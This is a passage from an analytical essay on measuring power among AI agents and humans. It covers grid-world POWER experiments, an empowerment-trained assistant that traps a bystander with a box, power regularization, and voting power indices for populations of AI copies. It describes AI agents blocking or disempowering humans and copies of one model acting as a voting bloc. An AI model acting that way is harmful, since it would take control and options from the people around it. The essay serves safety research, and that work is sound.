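The AI's POWER is how well it can do against this human, much as in the earlier definitions. The human's POWER is how well the human actually does with a policy that was optimal before the AI started learning, so it leaves out whatever the human could gain by adapting.

### Identical and unrelated goals

When both agents have the same reward function, they receive the same rewards, so their POWERs are equal in every state and perfectly correlated. On the nine-cell grid, the human then benefits more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER is 0.921 when the human is in a corner and the AI is in the centre, but 0.914 when they swap positions.

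With unrelated goals, the human still has more POWER in the centre, where it has the most moves, but it now has less when the AI is in the centre too. The AI also has more POWER in the centre, and the human's position barely affects the AI's POWER. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs is about −0.5. Harris and simonsdsuo call this *instrumental misalignment by default*, because unrelated goals are enough to make the correlation negative.

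They then made the goals partly similar, and found that the correlation between the agents' rewards had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their POWERs rose to zero. This threshold depends on how they mixed the goals. To get a reward correlation of 0.2, they gave the agents identical reward functions in 20 percent of the sampled pairs and unrelated ones in the other 80 percent. The POWER of each state is then a weighted average of its values under identical and unrelated goals. Making every pair of goals slightly similar could produce the same reward correlation but a different threshold.

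So we can't infer from the figure of 0.2 how closely a real AI's goals must match ours. Correlation is also a poor measure of alignment, as the researchers acknowledge. An AI's rewards could match a person's in almost every state and still be highest in the few states that are worst for that person, and a capable AI would try to reach those states.

### Why unrelated goals conflict here

The agents can pass through each other on this grid, so they conflict only because each has goals about the other's position. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, so would its POWER, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states would be exactly zero. Two goals can therefore be statistically unrelated and still concern the same things. An agent that books freight and one that writes advertisements might have little reason to care about each other's work but could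 still need the same servers.

A calculation for agents that care only about the next step illustrates how the negative correlation arises. Counting staying put, an agent has three options in a corner, four at the middle of an edge and five in the centre. The AI knows the human's policy, so it knows which cell the human will enter next. It can therefore choose the highest of three, four or five random rewards, which averages 0.75, 0.80 or 0.83 respectively, regardless of where the human is.

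The human doesn't know where the AI will go, so it has to choose the move with the best average reward over all the cells the AI might enter. The more of these cells there are, the closer the averages are to one another, and the less the human gains by choosing between them. From the centre, the human can expect a reward of about 0.69 if the AI is in a corner, but only 0.65 if the AI is also in the centre. Over all 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs is about −0.6, close to what the simulations found.

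In this one-step case, the human would do equally well if the AI moved at random, because the human loses only from not knowing where the AI will be. A weak optimizer can therefore produce the same correlation as a strong one. If the AI chooses noisily, with a rationality parameter of 0.1, and we score it by the reward it actually gets, the correlation is still about −0.6. But moving from a corner to the centre raises the AI's expected reward by only about 0.001, compared with 0.08 for a perfect optimizer. So a strong negative correlation doesn't show that the AI has much to gain.

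The conflict doesn't depend on the AI's advantage in learning either. If neither agent knows the other's goal, and both choose their moves the way the human does, the correlation is about −0.95. These calculations apply only to agents that look one step ahead. An AI that plans further can also learn to exploit the human's fixed habits.

### Getting in each other's way

Harris and simonsdsuo next used a maze with 31 cells, again with unrelated goals. They compared short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) with far-sighted ones (0.99). They also ran each version with a rule that the two agents could not share a cell, so one could block the other's path. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs in each case.

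| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The far-sighted pair was less opposed than the short-sighted pair as long as the agents could pass through each other. We might have expected the opposite, because in the researchers' single-agent maze experiments, a short-sighted agent had high POWER at many junctions, while a far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated in a few central cells, which seem easier to fight over.

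The rule against sharing a cell made the short-sighted agents less opposed, because it gave both a reason to stay apart. In one pair of examples, the human is in the same cell in both, while the AI is either beside it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could share a cell, the human had more POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.680) than at the junction (0.653), because the AI had fewer moves in the corridor. Under the new rule, the AI in the corridor blocked one of the human's moves, so the human had less POWER with the AI there (0.640) than at the junction (0.651). Being adjacent also lowered the AI's POWER.

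For far-sighted agents, the same rule gave the AI a chance to trap the human by standing at the exit of a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was in the corridor and the AI was two steps away from being able to block the exit. The human had unusually little POWER in those states. Blocking also restricts the AI, which has to stay at the exit to keep the human trapped. In a reply to a reader, Harris explained that the AI did better to keep its own options open than to block the human immediately, but that being able to block was still valuable.

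A short-sighted AI would ignore this opportunity because it gives later rewards little weight. At a discount factor of 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only 1 percent of its value. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 90 percent at 0.99. Although these weights rise gradually, Harris and simonsdsuo noticed while trying different discount factors that signs of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. They didn't publish the data for this observation, which comes from one corridor in one maze. But if the pattern is common, tests on agents that plan only a short way ahead could miss behaviour that appears when their successors plan slightly further.

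The corridor also shows why the definition of one agent's power over another matters. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures it by how much the other agent could reduce your reward by acting against you for a single step. By this definition, an agent that lowers your reward by 10 whatever it does has no power over you, because it can't lower it further. An AI two steps from the blocking position would have little power over the human in the corridor, because it couldn't trap the human in one move.

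*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a person who takes advice from an AI. It instead defines the person's power as what they could secure no matter what the AI told them. Applied to the maze, the same idea would count a human in the corridor as having little power even if the AI never intended to block the exit. Under the grid-world measure, the human's POWER falls only to the extent that the AI, averaged over its possible goals, acts in ways that reduce the human's reward.

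### Would weaker planners be safer?

The maze results give some support to the idea that agents with short planning horizons are less dangerous when they compete for space. Under that competition, the short-sighted agents both had reason to keep their distance, while the far-sighted AI could gain at the human's expense. Shorter planning seems to have removed a deliberate form of control over the other agent.

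But the overall correlation under the no-sharing rule was −0.45 for both pairs, so the short-sighted agents were no less opposed than the far-sighted ones. The correlation also counts every state equally, even those the agents would rarely visit. A few blocking positions therefore hardly affect it, though they could matter a great deal to a human trapped in one. However, weak optimizers can block a corridor by accident. If many agents wandered the maze at random, some would often be in the way.

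The experiments also cover only one kind of weakness, short-sightedness. The short-sighted agents still optimized perfectly within their horizon, and Harris and simonsdsuo didn't report any agents that chose noisily, settled for a good-enough option or acted mostly from habit. The human was in a sense the weaker agent, because it kept following an outdated policy, but that policy was optimal for a world in which the AI moved at random.

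### Two agents are not a population

The researchers acknowledge that their model describes an extreme case, with only two agents and an AI that has unlimited time to adapt to a human who never adapts back. When a reader asked how their definition would apply to chess, Harris replied that it wasn't very useful there, because it could only represent a human playing a superintelligent AI, not two roughly equal opponents. A million weak agents all adapting to one another are much more like equal opponents.

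The agents also have no uncertainty about the situation they learn in. The AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy, and the human never considers that the AI might start to pursue a goal. Another reader suggested that two agents building the same house might each protect themselves, because neither could be sure that the other would finish it properly, and they could end up fighting over resources despite having identical goals. Harris agreed that the model couldn't settle this. The perfect correlation between agents with identical goals therefore doesn't guarantee that they would cooperate if they couldn't see each other's intentions.

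Some of the results may also depend on the policy the AI follows while the human is learning, before the AI itself learns anything. In early tests, this policy affected the outcome fairly strongly. A human that learned alongside a predictable AI was usually easier to exploit later than one that learned alongside a random AI. Harris and simonsdsuo ran hundreds of experiments but reported only a few in detail, and they say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples. They suggest testing rewards that are rarer and more unequal than the uniform random ones they used, and investigating when misalignment by default fails to appear.

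Harris released their code as POWERplay in October 2022 to make such tests easier. It can reproduce the published figures and run new experiments with one or two agents. No published study appears to have used it for larger populations or weaker agents. The release is listed in LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)*, an index of forum posts with entries as late as January 2026, but none of the later titles seems to describe a study built on the code.

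Some later work models weaker agents, using different measures. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, several humans act from habit some of the time and otherwise choose noisily, which makes them weak optimizers in two of the ways described earlier. Their beliefs about what the others will do can also be wrong, so they need not reach an equilibrium. But the model contains only one AI, whose task is to increase the humans' power, so it doesn't cover many weak AIs pursuing goals of their own.

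## An assistant that helps one person at a bystander's expense

In the grid-world experiments, the AI reduced the human's POWER while pursuing a goal of its own, but an assistant can do the same without any such goal. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander on a small grid. They trained the assistant only to increase the user's control over their own future. In many layouts, the bystander ended up with less control than if the assistant had moved at random.

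This kind of training is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what the user wants. Giving someone more options seems helpful whatever their goal is, and it avoids the danger of pursuing a goal the assistant guessed wrong.

### Measuring a person's control

The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) describes as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. Formally, it is the most information that the agent's actions can send to its own later observations. If each course of action always has the same result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. Unlike POWER, it doesn't involve goals.

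*Effective empowerment* is the control a person has given how the assistant behaves. For person i in state s, with an assistant that follows policy π_A, we can write it as

E(i, s, π_A) = (1/n) Σₐ Σₓ Pₐ(x) log₂[Pₐ(x) / P(x)]

The person has n possible actions. Pₐ(x) is the probability that they will be in cell x a fixed number of steps later if they start with action a, and P(x) is the average of these probabilities over all n actions. The measure is zero if the person's first action doesn't affect where they end up.

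Suppose a person can step in four directions or stay put, and we look one step ahead. In an open space, the five actions lead to five different cells, which gives 2.32 bits. At the end of a corridor, four actions leave the person in place and one leads out, which gives 0.72 bits. If a box blocks the way out, the measure is zero.

Yang and colleagues estimated the measure by simulating the person's first action and letting everyone, including the assistant, move at random otherwise. The estimate therefore accounts for a box that already blocks the corridor, but not for the assistant's plans to put one there.

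### The box in the hallway

In the main examples, boxes trap the user in a corner at the start, while the bystander is free to move. Each person gets a reward for reaching their own goal, and one person's success takes nothing from the other. Both walk towards their goals by the shortest route. The assistant doesn't know either goal and learns by trial and error.

In the first example, the assistant can push and pull boxes next to it. It learned to free the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where the box trapped the bystander. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much without trapping the bystander. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but doing so would not have increased its reward.

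When the assistant could no longer pull boxes, it was less useful to the user but disempowered the bystander about as much. An assistant without a body, which could move any box on the grid, also disempowered the bystander. In a fourth example, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did this more often as training went on. As its use of the freeze increased, the bystander's empowerment fell and the user's rose, presumably because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way.

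All four objectives tested gave similar results. One was empowerment. The others rewarded the assistant for the number of positions the user could reach, for how unpredictable the user's final position was, and for how much the user's possible final states differed from one another.

To see how often this happens, the researchers made 110 versions of the first example by moving the goals and a key that people had to collect first. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal stood in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. But all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they are closer to one layout tested many times than to 110 independent tests.

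In a later version of the study, the researchers found disempowerment in 27 to 96 percent of automatically generated layouts, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. These figures don't measure how often it would happen in a home or a hospital, because the random layouts always started the user where boxes could trap them. The researchers also note that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time.

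### What it costs to protect the bystander

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. An assistant rewarded this way increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than with the original assistant, but the user earned less. In one layout described in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that moved at random, so the user lost only part of the original assistant's benefit.

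This remedy would be hard to use in a crowd, because the assistant would need to know what each bystander can do. Adding the two measures together also doesn't rule out harm. If trapping the bystander lowered their measure by 1 bit and raised the user's by 2, the assistant would still do it.

The later version also includes a theorem about when the bystander loses. It concerns actions that increase the user's empowerment while reducing the bystander's by at least a certain amount. Compared with some reference assistant, such as one that moves at random, the bystander is worse off if

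(extra harmful actions) × (minimum loss from each) > (any offsetting gains)

This is little more than arithmetic, but it doesn't require the assistant to be optimal. Suppose a harmful action is available at every step, and an assistant chooses it one percentage point more often than the reference assistant does. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the steps have a total weight of 100, so the assistant takes the equivalent of one extra harmful action. A weak optimizer can therefore disempower a bystander if its other actions don't offset the loss. The experiments didn't test this, since they compared trained assistants only with random ones.

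The power-seeking theorems don't cover such cases, because they are about whether an agent keeps its own options open. The assistant in the hallway example could shut itself down as soon as it had moved the box, and the bystander would still be trapped. If we looked only for agents that resist shutdown or gather resources for themselves, we would find nothing wrong with this assistant.

When a million assistants serve different customers, each customer is a bystander to almost all of them. Even an assistant with no goals of its own can reserve ten delivery slots so that its customer can choose later, which gives that customer more options and everyone else fewer.

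### How much harm one agent could do

Effective empowerment describes how much control a person has left. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis instead measure how much one agent could hurt another. Their *one-step adversarial power*, mentioned earlier in connection with the maze, is

power of j over i = (i's expected reward if everyone carries on as planned) − (i's expected reward if j first makes the single move that is worst for i)

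A small game illustrates the definition. You can share your work with a colleague or protect it, and your colleague can cooperate or attack. The table gives your reward.

| | Colleague cooperates | Colleague attacks |
|---|---|---|
| You share | 3 | 0 |
| You protect | 2 | 2 |

If you expect your colleague to cooperate, sharing earns you more, but it gives your colleague a power of 3 over you. Protecting your work reduces that power to 0. *Power regularization* subtracts λ times this power from your reward, so sharing is worth 3 − 3λ and protecting is worth 2. Protecting is therefore better when λ is above 1/3. In this game, that is the same as protecting your work whenever you think an attack is more than one third likely.

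Li and Dennis tested power regularization in a cooking game for two agents that share a reward. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. Both agents can use a nearby pot, and each has a private pot further away. The team makes nine soups if one agent uses the shared pot and eight if both use their private pots. However, the other agent could ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient.

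Agents trained only for task reward used the shared pot. The researchers also trained agents with λ set to 0.25, and calculated at each step how much harm a hostile move would do. Total power over each agent during the game fell by about 60 percent, from over 200 to about 80. Task reward fell by 10 percent, from 105 to 94.

In another version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The same method reduced the power over each agent from well over 100,000 to about 135, and again lowered the task reward by about a tenth. A simpler method, which gave the other agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a hostile move at each training step, left power at about 297,000 over one agent and 78,000 over the other. The hostile moves were probably too rare for the agents to learn from.

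These are large reductions in risk for a modest sacrifice, but they wouldn't have stopped the assistant from blocking the hallway. The agents learned to depend less on each other but didn't learn to restrain themselves for the sake of someone with different interests. The bystander would have needed another route, just as the cooks needed private pots.

One-step adversarial power can also be low after the harm is done. An assistant standing next to the box has a lot of power over the bystander because it could trap them with one push. Once the box is in the hallway, the bystander has little left to lose, so the assistant's measured power over them falls. We also need to measure effective empowerment to tell a safe bystander from a trapped one.

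### When several agents want control

The assistant increased someone else's empowerment, but agents can also try to increase their own. *Perception-action loops of multiple agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) analyses two agents whose actions affect the same environment. The environment limits their combined influence.

One of their examples works like a staircase light with two switches. I have complete control of the light if you leave your switch alone, but none if you flip it at random, because my switch is then as likely to turn the light off as on. Together we can have at most 1 bit of control, so when that bit is fully in use, any control I gain is control you lose. We can still share it by taking turns.

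In other cases, the agents barely interfere with each other. Suppose two agents stand on a line, and each can step left, step right or stay, but they can't share a tile. With two empty tiles between them, each of their nine combinations of moves has a different result, so they have 3.17 bits of joint control whether or not they coordinate. With one empty tile between them, both may try to enter it, and they have 2.92 bits if they act independently and 3 if they coordinate.

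Agents can benefit from each other's presence. Salge and colleagues describe a simulation in which agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction. An isolated agent had nothing to sense, so the agents gathered in groups, but they needed enough space to move. Salge and colleagues conclude that selfish empowerment maximization can resemble a zero-sum game, raise everyone's empowerment, or settle into something like a Nash equilibrium. Nobody had yet worked out in general which situations lead to which result.

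More recently, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, developed a way to calculate empowerment for larger groups. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its own influence. When two agents joined by a tendon each maximized their own empowerment, they cooperated if their strengths were similar, but the stronger one dominated if they were unequal. The researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents using a standard model in which neighbours usually come to move in the same direction. Agents maximizing their own empowerment instead split into two bands that moved in opposite directions.

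These simulations cover a population, but the agents only move around and don't use up anything the others need. Shah and colleagues also define an altruistic agent, which maximizes the empowerment of one other agent. Its objective, like the assistant's, gives no weight to anyone else.

### As the number of agents grows

With only one action and one outcome to control, the formula that Shah and colleagues use simplifies to

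empowerment = ½ log₂[1 + own influence / (background noise + interference)]

Suppose a person's own influence is 100, the background noise is 1, and each AI agent adds interference of 0.001. Without any agents, the person's empowerment is about 3.33 bits. One agent lowers it by less than 0.001 bits, while a million independent agents lower it to 0.07 bits. Removing any one of the million would make almost no difference, although together they have taken nearly all of the person's control.

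Copies can do this in much smaller numbers. If they all push the same way at the same time, and the person can't predict which way, the interference grows with the square of their number. A thousand copies acting together would therefore interfere as much as a million independent agents.

One-step adversarial power can miss the effect of a group. In the earlier example of agents acting from habit, a million agents take 50,000 of 100,000 spare servers. If one more agent turned hostile and took a server, a person who needed one could still get one. Each agent's power over that person is therefore zero, and so is the sum over all agents, even though together they could take every server.

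The measure changes abruptly when the supply falls from two servers to one. No single agent can deprive the person of a server while two are left, but any of the roughly 900,000 agents that don't yet have a server could take the last one, so each of them then has complete power over whether the person gets it.

For groups of more than two, Li and Dennis average the power of the other agents, and they leave open whether this is the best way to combine them. If getting a server is worth 1, the average would be zero with two servers left and about 0.9 with one left. It would be only one millionth if one agent in a million could deprive the person of everything and the rest were harmless. To account for what small agents can do together, we have to consider the combinations in which one more agent would change the outcome, as power indices do for voters.

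## Weighted voting: measuring the influence of many small agents

A power index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome in a voting body. Political scientists use these indices for bodies whose members have different numbers of votes, such as shareholder meetings and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

### Seventeen votes among six countries

From 1958 to 1972, six countries shared 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, and a proposal needed 12 of them to pass. The table compares each country's share of the votes with its score on the two best-known indices.

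| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 5/21 (23.8%) | 14/60 (23.3%) |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 3/21 (14.3%) | 9/60 (15%) |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg's vote had no influence. It would have mattered only if the other countries' yes votes added up to 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

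The Banzhaf index starts from how often a country is *decisive*, meaning that it could change the outcome by changing its own vote. With n members, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and

Penrose measure = (ways the others can vote that make the member decisive) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Belgium is decisive when the Netherlands and exactly two of the large states vote yes. There are three such pairs of large states, and Luxembourg can vote either way, so this happens in 6 of the 32 cases. Each large state is decisive in 10. The measures are 6/32 and 10/32, and the total for all six countries is 42/32. Dividing each country's measure by this total gives its Banzhaf index. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) trace the idea to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose and report that the lawyer John Banzhaf and others later reinvented it without knowing of his work.

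The Shapley–Shubik index is based on the order in which countries declare their support. The country whose votes bring the total to at least 12 is *pivotal*, and a country's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Luxembourg is never pivotal, so we can leave it out. Belgium is pivotal exactly when it comes fourth of the remaining five and a large state comes last, which has a probability of 1/5 × 3/4 = 9/60. The Netherlands has the same index, and the large states share the remaining 42/60 equally.

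Felsenthal and Machover stress that the two indices measure different things. The Penrose measure captures a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index estimates how much of a fixed prize each voter could expect if the winners bargained over how to divide it. With three voters, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3 under any rule that treats them alike. Each voter's Penrose measure is 1/2 under majority rule but only 1/4 if the vote must be unanimous. The Shapley–Shubik index can't show this shared loss of influence because its values always add up to 1.

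We also can't add up the Penrose measures of several members to get their joint influence. The measures for France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the three countries always voted together, their bloc would be decisive only 75 percent of the time.

Finally, the results depend on the exact voting rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), proposals that didn't come from the European Commission needed 12 votes and the support of at least four states. Under this rule, Luxembourg would have been decisive in one case out of 32, when the three large states voted yes and the other two small ones voted no.

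### One bloc and an ocean

Milnor and Shapley's *Values of Large Games II* (1978) analyses voting bodies in which a few major players vote alongside an "ocean" of individually insignificant ones. The term "ocean" suggests that the small players completely lack order or cohesion.

Suppose that a bloc has a fraction w of the votes, with w below one half, and that the ocean has the rest. A proposal passes by simple majority. If everyone lines up in a random order, the bloc is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, so the share of votes ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − w. The bloc is pivotal if that share is between 1/2 − w and 1/2, because adding w then takes the total past one half. This range has length w, out of a possible 1 − w, so

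Shapley–Shubik index of the bloc = w / (1 − w)

A bloc with 20 percent of the votes therefore has an index of 25 percent, and a bloc with a third of the votes has an index of 50 percent.

A second bloc lowers the first bloc's index, which Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, gives as (w₁/α)(1 − w₂/α), where w₁ and w₂ are the two blocs' shares of the votes and α is the ocean's. A bloc with 10 percent of the votes has an index of 11.1 percent when it is the only bloc. If another bloc has 30 percent, its index falls to 8.3 percent, which is less than its share of the votes.

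When one large voter faces many small ones, its Banzhaf index can be much higher than its Shapley–Shubik index. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated both indices for one voter with 20 percent of the votes and many equal small voters with the rest. With 50 small voters, the large voter's Banzhaf index is 48 percent. It rises to 74 percent with 100 and 99.9 percent with 300, while the Shapley–Shubik index stays at about 25 percent.

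*Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) explains that the two approaches differ only in how they randomly divide the voters into two camps. In Penrose's approach, an independent coin toss determines each voter's camp. A large population of small voters then splits almost exactly in half, so a bloc with 20 percent of the votes nearly always decides the outcome.

We get the Shapley–Shubik index if we draw a single probability of voting yes, uniformly from 0 to 1, and have everyone vote yes with that probability. The small voters now tend to lean one way, usually by too much for the bloc to reverse. Choosing between the indices therefore partly means deciding how correlated we think the small voters are.

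### A resolute hundred

Penrose also considered groups that always vote together. Suppose a bloc of 100 faces 9,900 voters who each decide by coin toss. The margin among the 9,900 has a standard deviation of about 99.5 votes. The bloc loses only if the margin against it exceeds 100, so it gets its way about 84 percent of the time.

Some of this success is luck, since even a voter with no influence is on the winning side half the time. Penrose corrected for this by doubling the probability of success and subtracting 1, which gives the probability of being decisive. The bloc has 1 percent of the votes and is decisive about 68 percent of the time. In a population of a million, a bloc of 1,000 would be decisive just as often with 0.1 percent of the votes, because the typical margin among the other voters grows only with the square root of their number.

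Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that forming a bloc can increase its members' power while lowering the average for the whole electorate. If our bloc decides how to vote by an internal majority, each member is decisive in about 5.5 percent of votes, compared with 0.8 percent if all 10,000 voted separately. For each outsider, the figure falls from 0.8 to 0.5 percent. The best size for the members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 140 in this example. Gelman notes that this prisoner's dilemma is unusual because cooperating, by forming a bloc, is the selfish choice.

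Penrose's result depends heavily on the outsiders voting independently. If their votes have a correlation of just 0.01, from a shared influence like the one in the earlier server example, the standard deviation of the lead rises to nearly 1,000 votes, and the bloc is decisive only 8 percent of the time. If we assume instead, as the Shapley–Shubik index does, that the outsiders all have the same probability of voting yes and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the bloc is decisive 1 percent of the time.

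The bloc also has less influence if the outsiders consistently favour one side, even slightly. If they vote independently but each votes yes 51 percent of the time, the bloc is decisive in about 16 percent of votes. Weak tendencies can therefore protect a population from a small organised minority, provided that most of them favour the same side.

Data on company shareholdings give some indication of which index works better in practice. Leech calculated both for Conder Group, a British company. Its largest shareholder had 35 percent of the votes, a Banzhaf index of 92 percent and a Shapley–Shubik index of 51 percent. The second-largest had 12.5 percent of the votes but a Banzhaf index of only 0.3 percent. At Aurora, where the largest shareholder had less than 3 percent of the votes, both indices were close to each shareholder's share of the votes.

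Felsenthal and Machover report that in an earlier study by Leech, the Banzhaf index agreed better with experts' judgements of how much power large shareholders had. This supports treating small shareholders as roughly independent, but doesn't show whether AI agents would be.

### Copies as a bloc, unrelated agents as an ocean

Suppose a million AI agents choose between two plans for dividing a data centre's computing capacity by simple majority vote. If 200,000 of them are copies of one model that always vote alike, and the rest are unrelated, the copies together have a Shapley–Shubik index of 25 percent. If the unrelated agents vote independently and at random, the copies practically always get the plan they want.

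Copies of a weak optimizer can decide a vote without all voting alike. Suppose that each of 200,000 copies independently votes for the model's preferred plan 51 percent of the time. On average, 102,000 vote for the plan and 98,000 against, so together they have about the same effect as a bloc of 4,000 that always votes for it. If the other 800,000 agents vote by coin toss, the plan's lead across the whole population has a standard deviation of about 1,000 votes. The average lead is about four times that, so the plan still wins practically every time.

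However, if the unrelated agents share a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1, reversing the copies' lean would change the outcome only about 0.5 percent of the time. Always voting alike would make the copies 50 times as influential in this case, but would make almost no difference if the unrelated agents voted independently.

Research on language models as judges suggests that even different models aren't much like an ocean of independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the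 shared errors. As with the shared mistakes described earlier, these results don't show that the models would support the same side in a conflict over resources.

Changing the majority required would also affect the copies' influence. If the copies always vote alike and the many other agents vote by coin toss, about 40 percent of all agents vote yes when the copies oppose a proposal, and about 60 percent when they support it. With a threshold of 65 percent, the proposal would fail either way, so the copies would almost never be decisive. But hardly anything would pass, which would suit whoever benefited from the existing allocation.

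Petróczy treats the voting threshold as a design choice. For the IMF's Board of Governors, whose 191 members have very unequal votes, a threshold of 58 or 59 percent brings the members' Banzhaf indices closest to their shares of the votes. Designers of a committee of AI agents could use the same method, but they would need to know which agents were likely to vote together.

### Committees of models and delegated votes

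Several papers apply power indices or related measures to groups of AI models, mostly to improve the group's performance on a task. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) concerns ensembles, groups of models that combine their answers, here by choosing the answer with the most votes. *InfluenceNet* (2025) uses neural networks to estimate both main indices for groups of agents. Such estimates are useful because the number of ways the voters can divide doubles with each additional voter.

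*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) used Shapley values, the more general measure behind the Shapley–Shubik index, to study a team of language-model agents of different sizes. An agent's Shapley value was the average improvement in the team's accuracy from adding it. When the team had no memory of earlier tasks, the largest agent had the highest value for every type and difficulty of task, even though the system sometimes chose another agent more often to do the work. The largest agent also contributed by helping to score the candidates as part of a jury.

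This is a good reason to look beyond which agent carries out a task, but an agent's contribution to accuracy isn't the same as its control over the decision. An agent could strongly influence the decision and make the result worse.

Delegation can also hide influence. In *liquid democracy*, voters can cast their own votes or pass them to someone else, who can pass them on again. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2020) extends the Banzhaf index to these systems. Someone who collects votes directly from many people is in a stronger position than someone who receives the same number through one intermediary, because the intermediary could withdraw nearly all of them. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (2023) extends the measure to cases where nobody yet knows who will delegate to whom.

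The same reasoning would apply if many people let AI assistants vote for them, though neither paper is about AI agents. If the assistants were copies of one model, whoever controlled the model's training or its shared instructions could change all their votes at once, even though no assistant had more than one vote.

### Random votes and random goals

Critics of power indices usually object that real voters don't vote at random. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis argued that the indices are useless for studying the European Union because they ignore what members want and how they negotiate.

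Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices measure only the power that comes from the voting rule itself, and that people who design a constitution shouldn't give a country more votes because of its current allies. The indices can also be a baseline for measuring how much power alliances add, and a rough long-term estimate of power when nobody can predict future disagreements.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that every division of the voters should get equal probability, because there are finitely many divisions and we have no reason to favour any of them. This is a good defence of using the indices to design rules, but it is much less convincing as a defence of using them to predict what a population of AI agents will do. In a population of 10,000, the assumption makes us 95 percent sure that between 49 and 51 percent will vote yes. We would be wrong to be that confident about agents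 that might share a model.

Some versions of the indices take relationships between voters into account. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes several, beginning with Guillermo Owen's 1977 adaptation of the Shapley–Shubik index for voters who already belong to known groups. Petróczy describes another approach, in which Aleskerov and colleagues estimated which IMF members would be willing to work together. When decisions needed 85 percent of the votes, the group of countries led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States, the opposite of what the standard indices imply. For AI agents, the groups could be sets of copies or agents with the same owner, but someone would have to find out how closely each group's members voted together.

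Correlation between voters also makes it less clear what influence means. Grimmett's *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems* distinguishes absolute from conditional influence. Absolute influence is the probability that changing one vote would change the outcome. Conditional influence is how much more likely a yes result is when that voter votes yes than when it votes no. The two are equal when votes are independent, but not in general. If a million copies of an agent always vote alike, each has a conditional influence of 1, because its vote perfectly predicts the result, but an absolute influence of 0, because changing its vote alone would not change the outcome.

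The indices, like POWER, rely on symmetry. POWER averages over the agent's own possible goals and, in its multi-agent form, takes the other players' strategies as given, whereas the Penrose measure averages over how the other voters might vote.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) links the two, since a decisive voter can choose between two outcomes and any other voter has only one. With random goals like those in the earlier POWER calculations, a choice between two outcomes has an average value of 2/3, and a single outcome has an average value of 1/2. If everyone else votes by coin toss, a voter's expected value is therefore 1/2 plus one sixth of its Penrose measure. That gives 0.55 for France in 1958 and 0.5 for Luxembourg.

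Averaging over everyone's goals can also justify treating votes as coin tosses. If each agent's goal is independent of the others' and equally likely to favour yes or no, its vote is equally likely to be either, however well it optimizes. Under these assumptions, an agent's Penrose measure is the same whether the others are strong optimizers, weak ones or have no goals at all. Optimization strength matters when the others' goals lean the same way. Very weak optimizers would still split almost evenly, so a resolute bloc would decide the outcome, while strong ones could outvote it.

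Finally, the indices require a formal decision rule, and agents that buy computing time or request servers don't vote. We could treat a shortage as an outcome with a threshold, as in the earlier example of the last spare server. But prices and waiting times often rise long before a resource runs out, and an agent can add slightly to both without being decisive for any outcome.

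## A shared fishery: models of very large populations

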